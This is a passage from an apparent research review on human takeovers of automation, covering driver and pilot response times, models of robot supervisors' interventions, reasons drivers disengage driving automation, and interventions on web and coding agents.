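The response time is therefore a fixed fraction of the time budget. If b is 0.315, the fraction is 27%, so the driver responds after 1.1 seconds when the budget is 4 seconds and after 2.2 seconds when it is 8 seconds.

Other rules give different slopes. A driver who brakes whenever 3 seconds remain will respond one second later for every extra second of budget, while a driver with a fixed reaction time won't respond any later. The data lie in between. Across takeover studies with budgets from 3 to 30 seconds, McDonald and colleagues found that drivers took 0.27 seconds longer for each extra second. A meta-analysis by Gold and colleagues found an increase of 0.33 seconds for budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds. In rear-end emergencies during manual driving, Markkula and colleagues found an increase of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

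The manual figure is the most relevant because those drivers had no request to respond to. But it doesn't settle the matter, because b was chosen in the calculation above to match the slope, and drivers who used some of whatever time they had would produce a similar slope.

### Failures that nobody announces

In a silent failure, the automation doesn't announce that it has failed, so the person has only evidence from the displays or the road. Gawron describes a 1968 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, in which pilots monitored an autopilot during simulated final approaches. When the autopilot went dead with no caution light, the pilots who noticed took 15.7 seconds on average. When it drifted at a quarter of a degree per second, they took 7.2 seconds. In a 1997 simulator study by Beringer and Harris, 24 pilots responded to a runaway roll within about 5 seconds, but needed between 13 and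 263 seconds when the attitude indicator drifted slowly.

These results fit accumulation of evidence, but they would also fit a pilot who acts when the error on the display exceeds a fixed size, because a slow drift takes longer to reach that size. An error growing at a quarter of a degree per second, for example, takes eight seconds to reach two degrees. Gai's experiment is more informative because his shifts stopped growing after one second.

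McDonald and colleagues found few direct studies of silent failures in cars. The closest was a 2014 experiment by Merat and colleagues, in which the automation switched itself off once the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steady the car. Much of that delay could have come from drivers missing the evidence because they were looking elsewhere. An accumulation model can represent this only if it also includes where people look.

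How fast evidence builds up may depend on whether the person is also controlling the system. In tracking experiments, Kessel and Wickens found that people noticed a change in the system faster when steering it than when monitoring an autopilot. They suspected that people felt the change through the steering hand, but detection was no worse with a joystick that offered no resistance. Ephrath and Curry found the opposite in simulated landings. Their 15 professional pilots were slower to notice a failure on an axis they were flying by hand. Rouse's explanation for the difference, which Gawron finds plausible, is that controlling helps when it supplies useful cues and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them. A person who supervises a robot without a hand on the 3D mouse gets none of those cues.

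### How quickly drivers answer a request

Most of the evidence on takeover timing in cars comes from takeover requests. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

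Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
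| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s |

The last row is based on five or fewer studies for each type of signal. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, to separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together. The model predicted an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds when the situation was urgent, the request was audible and the driver was doing a visual task. Doing the task on a handheld device raised this to 2.71 seconds, and making the situation less urgent raised it to 3.43. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious.

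Gold and colleagues' 2013 experiment is an early source for the effect of the time budget. Drivers with less time took over sooner and were more likely to brake, but they did not take over well. A short takeover time can therefore indicate danger rather than a well-prepared driver.

Drivers are faster in later takeovers, but according to Gold's meta-analysis the improvement shrinks with each repetition. Since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, the average takeover time is probably lower than it would be for someone surprised for the first time. Only five studies used a real car. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

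Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where they were longer on average (a correlation of 0.82). The accumulation model predicts this if drivers differ in their bounds, since a longer time budget multiplies everyone's response time by the same factor. But response times of many kinds become more variable as they get longer, so this is only weak support for the model.

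### What response times leave out

After a takeover request, a driver's response time depends on how long they need and how long they choose to take. Zhang and colleagues use a distinction from Summala's work on braking, between a driver's ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average. It would be wrong to infer from this delay that they were content with the automation's driving until then.

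In these studies, 486 of the 520 average takeover times followed a request, and a driver who was asked to take over may have thought the car was doing perfectly well. So these times can't show how bad the automation's action would have to be before the driver objected. Zhang and colleagues also excluded studies in which drivers could see the problem before the request, such as one with an obstacle that was visible three seconds earlier, because nobody could tell whether the driver was responding to the problem or the request. That was sensible for measuring response times, but it removed the cases in which a driver might have acted on their own judgement before the request.

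Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used nearly the reverse design. They showed 42 students videos of an automated car approaching hazards such as a broken-down truck. Each video paused for nine seconds before the car reacted, and the students said whether they would like to take over. There was no takeover request. Before the main series of 20 videos, half of the students watched the car succeed ten times in a row and the other half watched it fail ten times. The students who had seen it succeed were more often right about whether they needed to take over. This result is not very impressive, because the car handled between 14 and 19 of the 20 situations and leaving it alone was usually right.

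Earlier experience therefore affected whether the students wanted control, even though the hazard was the same. But the experimenters chose when the students decided by pausing the video, so the study can't show how long evidence would have had to build up before the students acted. The students also didn't have to drive the car afterwards. To measure a bound, researchers need a task where there may be nothing wrong and where people choose both whether to take over and when, as Gai's students chose when to press the button.

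### Which step to blame

RLIF gives a reward of −1 on the step just before the takeover. This still works if people react with a steady delay, but when they accumulate evidence, the delay depends on the fault. Gai's first student needed about 4 seconds for the largest shift and 21 for the smallest, or 42 and 209 steps at the peg arm's ten steps a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty that reaches the first faulty step is about −0.66 for the large fault and −0.12 for the small one. An attempt at the peg task lasts five seconds, so the smaller fault would usually go unpenalized unless the person's suspicion carried over to the next attempt.

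Faults also differ in which steps deserve the penalty. The steady arm lost 0.1 in each of the five seconds, but only the end of the fifth gets the −1. The slipping arm lost 0.4 in a single bad move, which gets 0. A learner that aims to avoid takeovers will therefore prefer the slip to the lag. This preference is defensible over the whole five seconds, because the steady arm lost 0.5 in total, more than the slipping arm. But under the value-threshold assumption, the labels are judgements of single actions, and the preference is backwards because the slip was four times as bad as any one second of the lag.

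Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If people accumulate evidence before taking over, the reward also depends on how much they had already accumulated, which the robot's cameras can't detect. The same small lag in the same position gets a reward of −1 if the person was about to lose patience and 0 if they had just started watching, so the algorithm can only learn an average of the two.

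EIL's 15-step window handles a short delay better, but at ten steps a second it covers only 1.5 seconds. If a fault lasts 42 steps before the person takes over, the first 27 faulty steps fall outside the window, and EIL labels them good enough. With a longer window, EIL would label harmless steps as bad whenever a fault is sudden and the person reacts quickly.

Some of the delay before a takeover depends on the supervisor rather than the robot. If holding a phone slows a robot supervisor as much as it slows a driver, the penalty lands 13 steps further from the cause. If the second takeover of a session comes a second sooner than the first, as it does in cars, the penalty lands 10 steps closer. A window that suited the start of the session is then too long by the end.

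Gai's test may give a better way to choose which steps to blame. The total rises from zero once a fault begins, so the last time it was zero is a natural estimate of when the fault began. Nobody can log that moment, because the total is in the supervisor's head. A learner could run the test itself, using its own estimates of how well each step went, and label everything since the last zero as bad. But the learner would then be deciding which steps the person had objected to, and if its estimates were good enough for that, it would need the person's takeovers less.

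## Whether takeovers track the value of the current action

The value-threshold assumption is about one action at one moment, so testing it directly requires a measure of how good that action was. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored the actions in the 200,000 steps logged while the eight people supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. To do this, they trained a separate reference policy for each task until it performed well, along with a value function that estimates the future reward from any state. Below, Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the reference policy, and V*(s) is the value of following the reference policy from state s.

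They first divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the best action in the same state. This ratio was nearly identical at takeovers and at other moments, though it should be lower at takeovers if people take over because the current action is bad. Progress, the rise in V* over the last k steps, better distinguished takeovers from other moments. Takeovers followed stretches in which V* had levelled off or dropped. Progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for every participant and every task, and this consistency is reassuring because the study was small.

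Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that the decision isn't Markovian, meaning that it depends on more than the present state and action. Their simulated overseers therefore follow a progress-aware model:

P(takeover at step t) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

Here α is the chance of a takeover when progress is below the threshold δ, and β is the chance when it isn't. This has the same form as equation 5.1, but the threshold is on the change in value instead of the gap in value between two actions.

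### A threshold on value and a threshold on its change

Suppose two supervisors watch a robot arm that starts 30 steps from success, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success. One takes over when the latest action is worth over 3% less than the best one. The other takes over when the value has risen by less than 0.02 in the last nine steps.

| What the arm does | Latest action, as a share of the best | Change in value over nine steps | Supervisor who judges actions | Supervisor who judges progress |
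|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the hole | 100% | +0.07 | Lets it run | Lets it run |
| Stands still | 99% | 0 | Lets it run | Takes over |
| Backs away steadily | 98% | −0.06 | Lets it run | Takes over |
| Heads for the hole, then starts a move that will cost 40 steps | 67% | +0.07 | Takes over | Lets it run |

The supervisor who judges actions never takes over from a stuck arm, because each wasted step lowers the value by only 1%. A supervisor who judges progress instead can't prevent an accident, because V* is the value if the reference policy acts from now on. That policy could still save a glass jar that the arm is about to hit, so V* stays high until the jar can no longer be saved.

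A safety driver who brakes before a collision is therefore hard to describe with the progress-aware model. In the three simulated tasks, nothing could break and the arm could always try again, so people had little reason to take over before something went wrong. The model may suit that kind of supervision but not driving.

### How well the model predicts takeovers

Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted. The last two columns are calculated from these figures and the 8.4% takeover rate that the random rule implies.

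| Rule | Precision | Recall | Predicted takeovers per 1,000 moments | Correct, out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |
| Value of the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |

Judging by progress predicts takeovers better than judging by the current action. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.27 for the progress rule and 0.18 for the action rule. Predicting a takeover at every moment would score 0.15, only slightly below the action rule.

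Even the best rule is wrong about five times in six when it predicts a takeover. Some of those errors may be early predictions. If progress stays below the threshold for six steps and the person takes over on the sixth, the rule is right once and wrong five times, a precision of 17%. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

It is also unclear whether these results are predictions. Teegavarapu and colleagues report tuning k and δ on held-out human data and measuring precision and recall on held-out human data, but they don't say that the two sets were different. If they were the same, the figures show how well the model fits the data it was tuned on, not how well it predicts new takeovers. The risk of overfitting is modest with only two tuned numbers. I worry more about the comparison, because they describe a search for the best settings of their own model but none for the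 action rule.

The fitted settings are also odd. The best window was nine steps and the best δ was −0.158, so an arm that stands still, with a change of 0, doesn't fall below the threshold. If values run from 0 to 1, an arm that backs away for nine steps loses at most 0.09, and only a real setback, such as knocking the object away, would lower the value by 0.158. Each setback stays in the window for nine steps, so the model would need about three setbacks in every 100-step attempt to predict takeovers at 29% of moments. The learned values may jump around a lot, or they may run on a larger scale, on which −0.158 is close to no change. Until that is settled, the model could describe people who react to stalling or people who react to setbacks.

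### Why single actions look alike

The ratio test may be unable to detect a bad action. Backing away for one step delays success by two steps, one away and one back, so if only success is rewarded, the action is worth 98% of the best one. Few single steps can do much more harm. The ratios would be close to 1 almost everywhere, even if supervisors could judge every action perfectly, and errors in the learned values could easily hide the small differences.

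Progress has a wider range because it adds up the same differences. If the task is predictable and there is no reward before success, the action value equals the discounted value of the next state, so

Q*(s_t, a_t) / Q*(s_t, a*) = γ × V*(s_{t+1}) / V*(s_t)

where a* is the best action. Multiplying these ratios over the last k steps gives

product of the ratios = γᵏ × V*(s_t) / V*(s_{t−k})

For the arm that backs away for nine steps, both sides come to about 0.83. So if progress was poor before a takeover, some actions in the window must have been worse than the best ones. The data therefore show at most that the latest action isn't the one that matters, not that people ignore the value of actions.

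Reaction time alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a supervisor objects to a single bad move and takes over half a second later. By then, the robot's current action may be good, while the value is still lower than it was before the bad move. A supervisor who adds up evidence over several seconds would produce a similar pattern. If the simulated arm ran at ten steps a second, like the peg arm, the nine-step window would last 0.9 seconds, not much longer than it takes to notice something and move a hand. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the action ratios at each step before a takeover. A single low ratio a consistent number of steps before takeovers would suggest a delayed reaction, and a run of slightly low ratios would suggest accumulation.

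The study's protocol listed insufficient progress as a reason to take over, so takeovers followed poor progress partly because operators were doing what they were asked.

Instructions can also push the timing the other way. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* includes a written procedure in which the operator steers the robot throughout the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot deviates severely, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out, and takes over from the start of the next attempt only after five failures in a row. Under this procedure, some of the worst actions lead to no takeover, and some takeovers begin before the robot has done anything. According to the paper, operators can't follow the procedure strictly, but a value threshold fitted to the resulting data would still mostly reflect the procedure.

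### Corrections that score worse than the robot

Under equation 5.1, the person's action should be better than the robot's in the large majority of takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the person's action had a higher Q* in only 51.8% (close to chance) to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

The corrections do no better on other measures. From a state where the best action leads to success in 20 steps, the average correction would lead to success in about 63, compared with 38 for the recorded human demonstrations. Of the stretches that people steered, 83.0% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% ended further from the goal than they began.

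These results are a problem for the idea that people take over because their next action is better by a fixed margin, but less of a problem for the idea that they take over because the outcome will be better. For example, an arm might hover beside the hole until time runs out. Its next small movement wastes only one step, so it scores 99% as high as the best action, because Q* is calculated as if the reference policy chose every later action. A person who takes over might begin with a clumsy move that wastes five steps and scores 95%. The person's action scores lower than the robot's, but the person will get the peg in and the robot won't.

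The supervisor has to compare the value of leaving this robot in charge with the value of steering it themselves. The reference values leave out both the robot's later mistakes and the person's, and they are not the supervisors' own values. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that people and robots may settle on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A value function trained mostly on grasps from the right could underrate a good approach from the left.

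### Parents and hockey clothes

*When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison explicit in a model of parents. In the model, a parent watches a child struggle with a task and doesn't know how skilled the child is. Teegavarapu and colleagues cite the paper to support the idea that people respond to ability over time.

At each second, the child either succeeds or fails. The parent's belief about the child's skill behaves like a count of a successes and f failures, so the expected chance of success is m = a/(a + f), and every failure adds 1 to f. Let C be the value of the child succeeding alone, P the value of the parent finishing the task, and w the cost of waiting another second. The value of the situation is

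V(f) = max(P, −w + m × C + (1 − m) × V(f + 1))

The parent takes over when P is the larger term. Since m can only fall while the child keeps failing, waiting can't become more worthwhile, so the rule simplifies to taking over when m × (C − P) is less than w.

Suppose C is 1, P is 0.5 and w is 0.04, so the parent takes over when the chance of success drops below 8%. A parent who starts with a = 1 and f = 9 gives the child a 10% chance. After three failures the chance is 1 in 13, or 7.7%, and the parent takes over. A parent who differs only in starting with a = 1 and f = 4 gives the same child a 20% chance and takes over after eight failures. Either parent can take over even if the last attempt was no worse than the first, because each failure is evidence about the next attempt.

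Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behavior of 60 parents at a children's museum, whose four- and five-year-olds had to put on hockey clothes in 11 steps, such as fastening a strap on a shin guard. They measured how hard each step was by having another 20 children do the steps alone. Half of the parents had read a note saying that getting dressed teaches children life skills, and the other half a note that didn't mention learning. Parents took over more on harder steps and when they thought their child was less capable. They took over less if they had read the note about learning. Among parents who thought their child was highly skilled, the difficulty of a step had no reliable effect on how much they took over.

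This is decent evidence that beliefs and payoffs both matter, since the note changed takeovers without changing what the children could do. It is weaker evidence for the model. Shachnai and colleagues recorded whether a parent completed each step, not how long they waited, so the data hardly test the part of the model in which parents update their beliefs second by second. Parents also rated their child's skill after the session, so they might have judged the child by how much help they had just given.

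The model matches the pattern of takeovers better than versions without skill beliefs or difficulty, but it has two settings fitted to the same data, and its implications about parents are hard to believe. A strap that takes a child 20 seconds on average has a 5% chance of success each second. According to the model, a parent who rates the child 3 out of 5 starts out believing the chance is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and so expects the strap to take more than two hours. The fitted value of learning also makes the child's success worth 21 times as much to parents who read the note. The model probably includes the right considerations, but these numbers can't be measurements of what parents think.

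### Other attempts to predict real takeovers

The ten-person study by Korkmaz and Bıyık supported a threshold on the perceived value gap. The results from the simulated arm appear to conflict with this, but the two tests differ. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared progress with the value of the robot's actual action, whereas the MILE formula uses the action that the person expected, so they didn't test that formula. The formula has no memory, but the networks in MILE received the previous three time steps along with the current one, so the fitted model could have picked up a little about whether the arm was moving or stuck.

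Web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in a browser, allow a test that doesn't use value functions. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people worked with an agent and could take over at any step. They trained language models to predict a takeover from the history of the session, the current page and the agent's proposed action. The best model had an F1 score of 0.302 for takeovers, compared with 0.257 for predicting a takeover at every step. Its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as for never predicting one.

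So a predictor with access to the whole history still did poorly. The test set had only 251 steps, about 37 of them takeovers, and the training set had 1,247, so more data might help. But Guo and colleagues split the data by session, so the same people could appear in both sets, which should have made the task easier than predicting a stranger's behaviour. The study doesn't favour one theory of takeovers over another, but its results make it less likely that the progress-aware model's low precision is peculiar to that model.

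Two robot studies suggest that people's takeovers depend on more than a single measure of how good an action is. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), a model that used several features of a robot's motion was better at predicting when people would correct it than a baseline that used only how close the motion was to optimal. The advantage was largest when the data included late corrections, and participants often waited until the end of the task to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people who had supervised an exploring robot explained why they had stepped in. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to progress. One participant first gave the robot some time to sort out the problem. These explanations came after the fact, but they fit the progress account and the idea that people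 respond to what they can easily see.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) builds a similar idea into a learning method. The method assumes that a supervisor takes over when accumulated error reaches a threshold, which is low for a focused expert and high for a distracted one. This assumption adds no evidence about real supervisors, but differences in attention are a plausible reason for the threshold to vary.

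### Which versions of the assumption survive

The version in equation 5.1, applied to the robot's action at the instant of the takeover, predicts takeovers only slightly better than chance, and people's own actions often score lower than the ones they replace. It might do better with reference values that could detect small differences between actions, but nobody has shown this.

Much of the assumption still holds if we allow for a delay. EIL attributes a takeover to the 15 steps before it and assumes only that something in those steps was bad, which a drop in value before takeovers would lead us to expect. The data can't show whether the person objected to one of the steps or to all of them together. A threshold on progress also remains plausible, at least for tasks in which the main failure is getting stuck. It is closer to the original assumption than it seems, because in a predictable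 task it is a threshold on the sum of recent value gaps.

MILE's proposal that people take over when the gap they perceive passes a threshold remains unsettled. Data from ten people give it some support, but it hasn't been tested against a rule based on progress. If people expect a stuck robot to stay stuck, the gap they perceive will grow as they watch, and the formula could predict takeovers after a stall without a separate rule for progress. But that prediction would depend entirely on people's expectation, which the formula doesn't explain.

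The most defensible version of the claim is that people take over when they expect a better future with themselves in charge than with the robot in charge, allowing for the effort of taking over. This fits the stuck arm, the clumsy corrections and the parents. But it can explain any takeover if we assume the person held a suitable belief about those futures, so testing it requires a measure of belief that doesn't come from the takeovers themselves.

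Researchers could measure part of this in a simulator. They could save the robot's policy at each takeover, restart it from the same state without supervision, and count how often it succeeds before time runs out. They could compare that success rate with the rate after the person took over, and ask supervisors at random moments how likely they think the robot is to finish. If takeovers followed the supervisors' estimates more closely than the robot's real chances, supervisors would be applying their threshold to perceived value. If takeovers followed neither, they would need another explanation.

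## Whether all takeovers express the same judgement

Even if people take over when they expect a better future with themselves in charge, they may mean different things by "better". One driver may grab the wheel to avoid a crash because the car is about to run a red light, while another may grab it for fun because the road ahead is empty and winding. Equation 5.1 and the MILE formula describe both takeovers with one quantity and one threshold, so a learner would treat them as the same criticism of its driving.

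### Why drivers switch the automation off

Most of the evidence on why drivers take over comes from asking them. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Nordhoff sorted their answers into 35 reasons for disengagement, which means any return to manual control, whether the driver or the car starts it.

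| Reason for switching to manual | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Expecting the car to fail | 138 |
| Uncomfortable passengers | 28 |
| Unnatural driving by the car | 22 |
| Frustration and stress | 17 |
| Enjoyment of manual driving | 17 |
| Being in a hurry, or on a very short trip | 14 |
| Reckless driving by others | 14 |
| Avoiding other drivers' anger | 12 |
| Embarrassment | 2 |

The top reason is close to the MILE formula. These drivers took over before a manoeuvre because they trusted their own skill more than the car's. Some were probably wrong. One passenger told a driver who had taken over in a turn that the car would have made it, "but it looked scary".

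Other takeovers had little to do with how well the car would have driven. One driver switched Autopilot off at traffic lights to use the car's full acceleration, and another didn't bother with the automation when fetching a sandwich from around the corner. A third switched it off because a woman standing on the corner with her dog might see the car make a terrible turn.

The counts are crude. A program recorded a mention whenever a keyword for the reason appeared within ten words of a keyword for disengaging, so one talkative driver could supply many mentions. The program also missed some mentions, because embarrassment has a count of 2 even though Nordhoff listed a reason only if at least five people had brought it up. Even so, the counts favour the value-threshold assumption. Of about 1,160 mentions across all 35 reasons, roughly one in ten concerns the driver's own state or other people,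 and most of the rest concern what the car did or couldn't handle.

Enjoyment looks much more important in a survey. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, asked 628 drivers whether they agreed with statements about when they disengage. Of these drivers, 76% said they disengage when they don't trust the system, 68% when driving is fun, 26% when they get bored and 22% when they get sleepy.

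These figures are shares of people rather than of takeovers, so someone who switches to manual for fun once a month can give the same answer as someone who does it every day. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited their respondents at Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, in owners' clubs and online forums, and among employees of Toyota Motor Europe, and 81% were men. They also excluded anyone who used the automation less than once a month, which removed the people who had mostly given up on it. Both studies depend on drivers knowing and remembering their own reasons. Drivers answering an open-ended question probably also recall near-misses more readily than pleasant drives, which could explain why enjoyment came up so rarely in the interviews.

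In the survey, drivers who trusted the automation more were less likely to switch it off for being distracting or unnecessary, but trust had no significant relationship with switching it off for fun. This suggests that a takeover for fun is poor evidence that the driver distrusts the automation.

Sleepiness can lead drivers either to use automation or to avoid it. In the survey, 62% disagreed that they disengage when sleepy, but one interviewed driver had left Full Self-Driving Beta off for a whole trip because they were tired and the system needed constant attention. Tiredness makes people worse at driving, which is a reason to leave the automation on, but also worse at supervising it, which is a reason to turn it off.

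Feng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, asked 277 drivers in Hefei how willing they would be to take over in various imagined situations. The answers fell into four groups: bad weather, difficult roads, negative states such as being upset, and good moods. The groups correlated with one another, so a general readiness to take over may influence all four, but the answers about mood evidently measured something different from the answers about roads. The drivers answered after watching a 28-second video about automated cars, so they were guessing how willing they would be.

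### What records from test cars can show

California requires companies testing automated cars on its roads to report their disengagements, which provides a record that doesn't depend on drivers' memory. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015 in *Autonomous Vehicles*. They distinguished automatic disengagements, in which the car detects a failure and tells the driver to take over, from manual ones, in which the driver takes over unprompted.

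Months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more manual ones. The correlation was 0.73, or 0.82 for running totals. Dixit and colleagues think this is mainly because drivers who have seen the automation disengage more often trust it less, and so take over more often themselves.

Road conditions could produce the same correlation without any change in trust. Suppose a car disengages itself 4 times per 1,000 miles in dry months and 8 times in wet months, because rain interferes with its sensors. Its drivers also take over at the same rates, because they don't like letting a computer drive in the rain. The two rates correlate perfectly, though no driver has reacted to an automatic disengagement. Construction zones and poor lane markings could have the same effect, and the companies reported both as causes of disengagements. A software update that improves the car's driving overall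 would also lower both rates.

Combining companies could also inflate the correlation. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported both types of disengagement, at overall rates of about 1.1 and 980 per 1,000 miles. If both types were much more common at Mercedes-Benz, pooling the two companies' months would produce a high correlation even if the two rates were unrelated within each company. The higher correlation for running totals adds little evidence, because each month's total includes all the earlier months. A better test would check whether individual drivers take over more often on the same stretch of road after the car has disengaged itself.

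Google had also removed most of the drivers' motives for taking over from its records before anyone analysed them. Its test drivers could take control whenever they felt it necessary, including for comfort, but Google reported a manual disengagement only if safe operation required it, which left 69 in 424,331 miles. In Google's simulations of what would have happened had the driver not taken over, 13 of the 69 ended in a collision. Google judged the other 56 safety-critical for reasons such as misread traffic lights or failures to yield to pedestrians. An algorithm trained on these 69 cases would learn that people take over only for safety.

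By contrast, in its 2018 report to California, cited by Feng and colleagues, Uber classed 64,363 of 70,165 manual interventions, about 92%, as preventive and attributed them to "excessive caution". That is the company's judgement, and its drivers might have considered their caution ordinary. The difference between 69 and 70,165 must partly reflect how much each company drove and how good its software was, but it also reflects what each company counted, so the two figures can't be used to compare the drivers' thresholds for taking over.

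### Stepping in on a web agent

Most of what counts as good driving is the same for a driver and their car, but a person using a web agent may not have decided what they want until they see what the agent does.

In the web-agent study by Guo and colleagues, each of the 20 participants did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choice. The researchers used the participants' notes and answers after the tasks to identify three reasons for stepping in.

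- The agent made an error, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or it repeated the same useless action.
- The agent did something the person didn't want. Sometimes it ignored an instruction, such as a price limit. At other times, the person hadn't given the instruction, and realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when the agent picked the wrong one.
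- The page was too difficult for the agent, for example because it had a captcha or an awkward drop-down menu. Guo and colleagues also include people who stopped the agent in advance to prevent a mistake, especially one that they couldn't undo.

A penalty for the step before the takeover means something different in each case. After the useless repetition, it is accurate. After the toothpaste, it penalizes an action that was reasonable given what the agent knew. The agent should learn to ask about the brand, and if it learned to avoid this toothpaste instead, it would get the next customer's order wrong. At the captcha, the penalty correctly marks something the agent can't do, but the agent can't learn how to do it from the penalty.

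People also differed in how they stepped in. Guo and colleagues described each participant by how often they took over, how much they did themselves, how late in the task they did it, and whether they gave control back. An algorithm then divided the participants into four groups. One group rarely intervened. Another usually stepped in late and finished the task themselves. The other two shared the work with the agent. One of these intervened often, while the other intervened a few times early on and then reliably handed control back.

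Guo and colleagues told the algorithm to split the 20 people into four groups, so the number four means little. The hands-off group is more informative because its members never took over. At the average length of these tasks, a person watches the agent take about 130 steps over 20 tasks. With the 5% error rate in equation 5.1, the chance of no takeovers in 130 steps is about one in 800, even if the agent never errs. The equation could describe these people only with a different β, and perhaps a much larger δ, than it uses for everyone else.

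Guo and colleagues report that training raised the accuracy of predicted takeovers by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because, before training, the better of their two models predicted a takeover at most steps and so was right on only 23.9% of all steps. Training mostly taught it to predict fewer takeovers. Its timing score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.187 to 0.303. Claude 4 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model without this training, scored 0.293.

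The model trained further on a group's own takeovers generally predicted their timing best, which suggests that the groups differ. The exception was the group that finished tasks themselves, whose takeovers were better predicted by the model trained on the frequent interveners. However, this group's data contained only 11 takeovers.

Guo and colleagues also built a version of the agent that asks the user for input only when the model expects a takeover, and people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original agent. But only 4 of the original 20 participants tried the new version. The other 12 ratings came from new people, so the comparison is largely between different people.

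### When customer service workers step in

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba in which customer service workers supervised an AI system that answered customers on the shopping platform Taobao. Of the system's 11,069 chats, a monitoring algorithm handed 44.1% to a worker because the question was too hard for the AI, and 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated. Workers stepped in on their own judgement in another 12.3%, and the AI finished the remaining 35.0% alone.

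Workers started only about one takeover in five. In a log that didn't record who started each one, most of the takeovers would reflect the monitoring algorithm's thresholds.

Alibaba didn't record why workers stepped in unprompted. Wang and colleagues read the chats and concluded that workers did so because of both technical difficulties and unhappy customers. Workers had little financial reason to intervene, because they were paid the same for a chat whether the AI or a person resolved it. They also handled about three chats at once on average, so they probably hadn't looked at some of the chats they left alone.

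How well these unprompted takeovers turned out depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. Where workers had stepped in unprompted, customers were 3.2 percentage points less likely to contact the company again about the same problem, though the evidence for that difference is weak. They also rated the service about half a point lower on a five-point scale. These chats therefore went at least as well as the ones without AI if value means solving the problem, but worse if it means pleasing the customer. A designer fitting a single value function to the takeovers has to choose between the two, and the takeovers don't show which one the workers had in mind.

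### What changes with experience

A person's threshold may also change as they get to know the system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

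Trust alone doesn't easily explain why experienced users interrupt more often, since people who trust the agent enough to let it run unattended should interrupt it less. Anthropic attributes the increase to a change in strategy. New users approve each action, so they can stop a bad one at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If Anthropic is right, users may correct the agent about as often as they did before, but more often by interrupting it.

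If a learning agent were penalized for every interruption, it would get 80% more penalties from experienced users than from new ones, even if its quality stayed the same. Other explanations for the difference in interruptions are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder work, and people who disliked it may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

The product's settings matter as well. When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic notes that part of the trend may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Anthropic has since changed the default on most plans to a mode that needs far less manual review, partly because users were approving 97% of the prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A new user today therefore starts out more like an experienced user did under the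 old default, whatever they think of the agent.

### Can every motive count as value?

A defender of the value-threshold assumption can accept all these motives, because comfort, enjoyment, saved effort and freedom from embarrassment are worth something to the person and so should be included in the action value. On this view, the driver on the winding road takes over because they value driving it by hand more than being driven, and the same rule explains the driver at the red light. Economists reason similarly when they infer what people value from what they choose.

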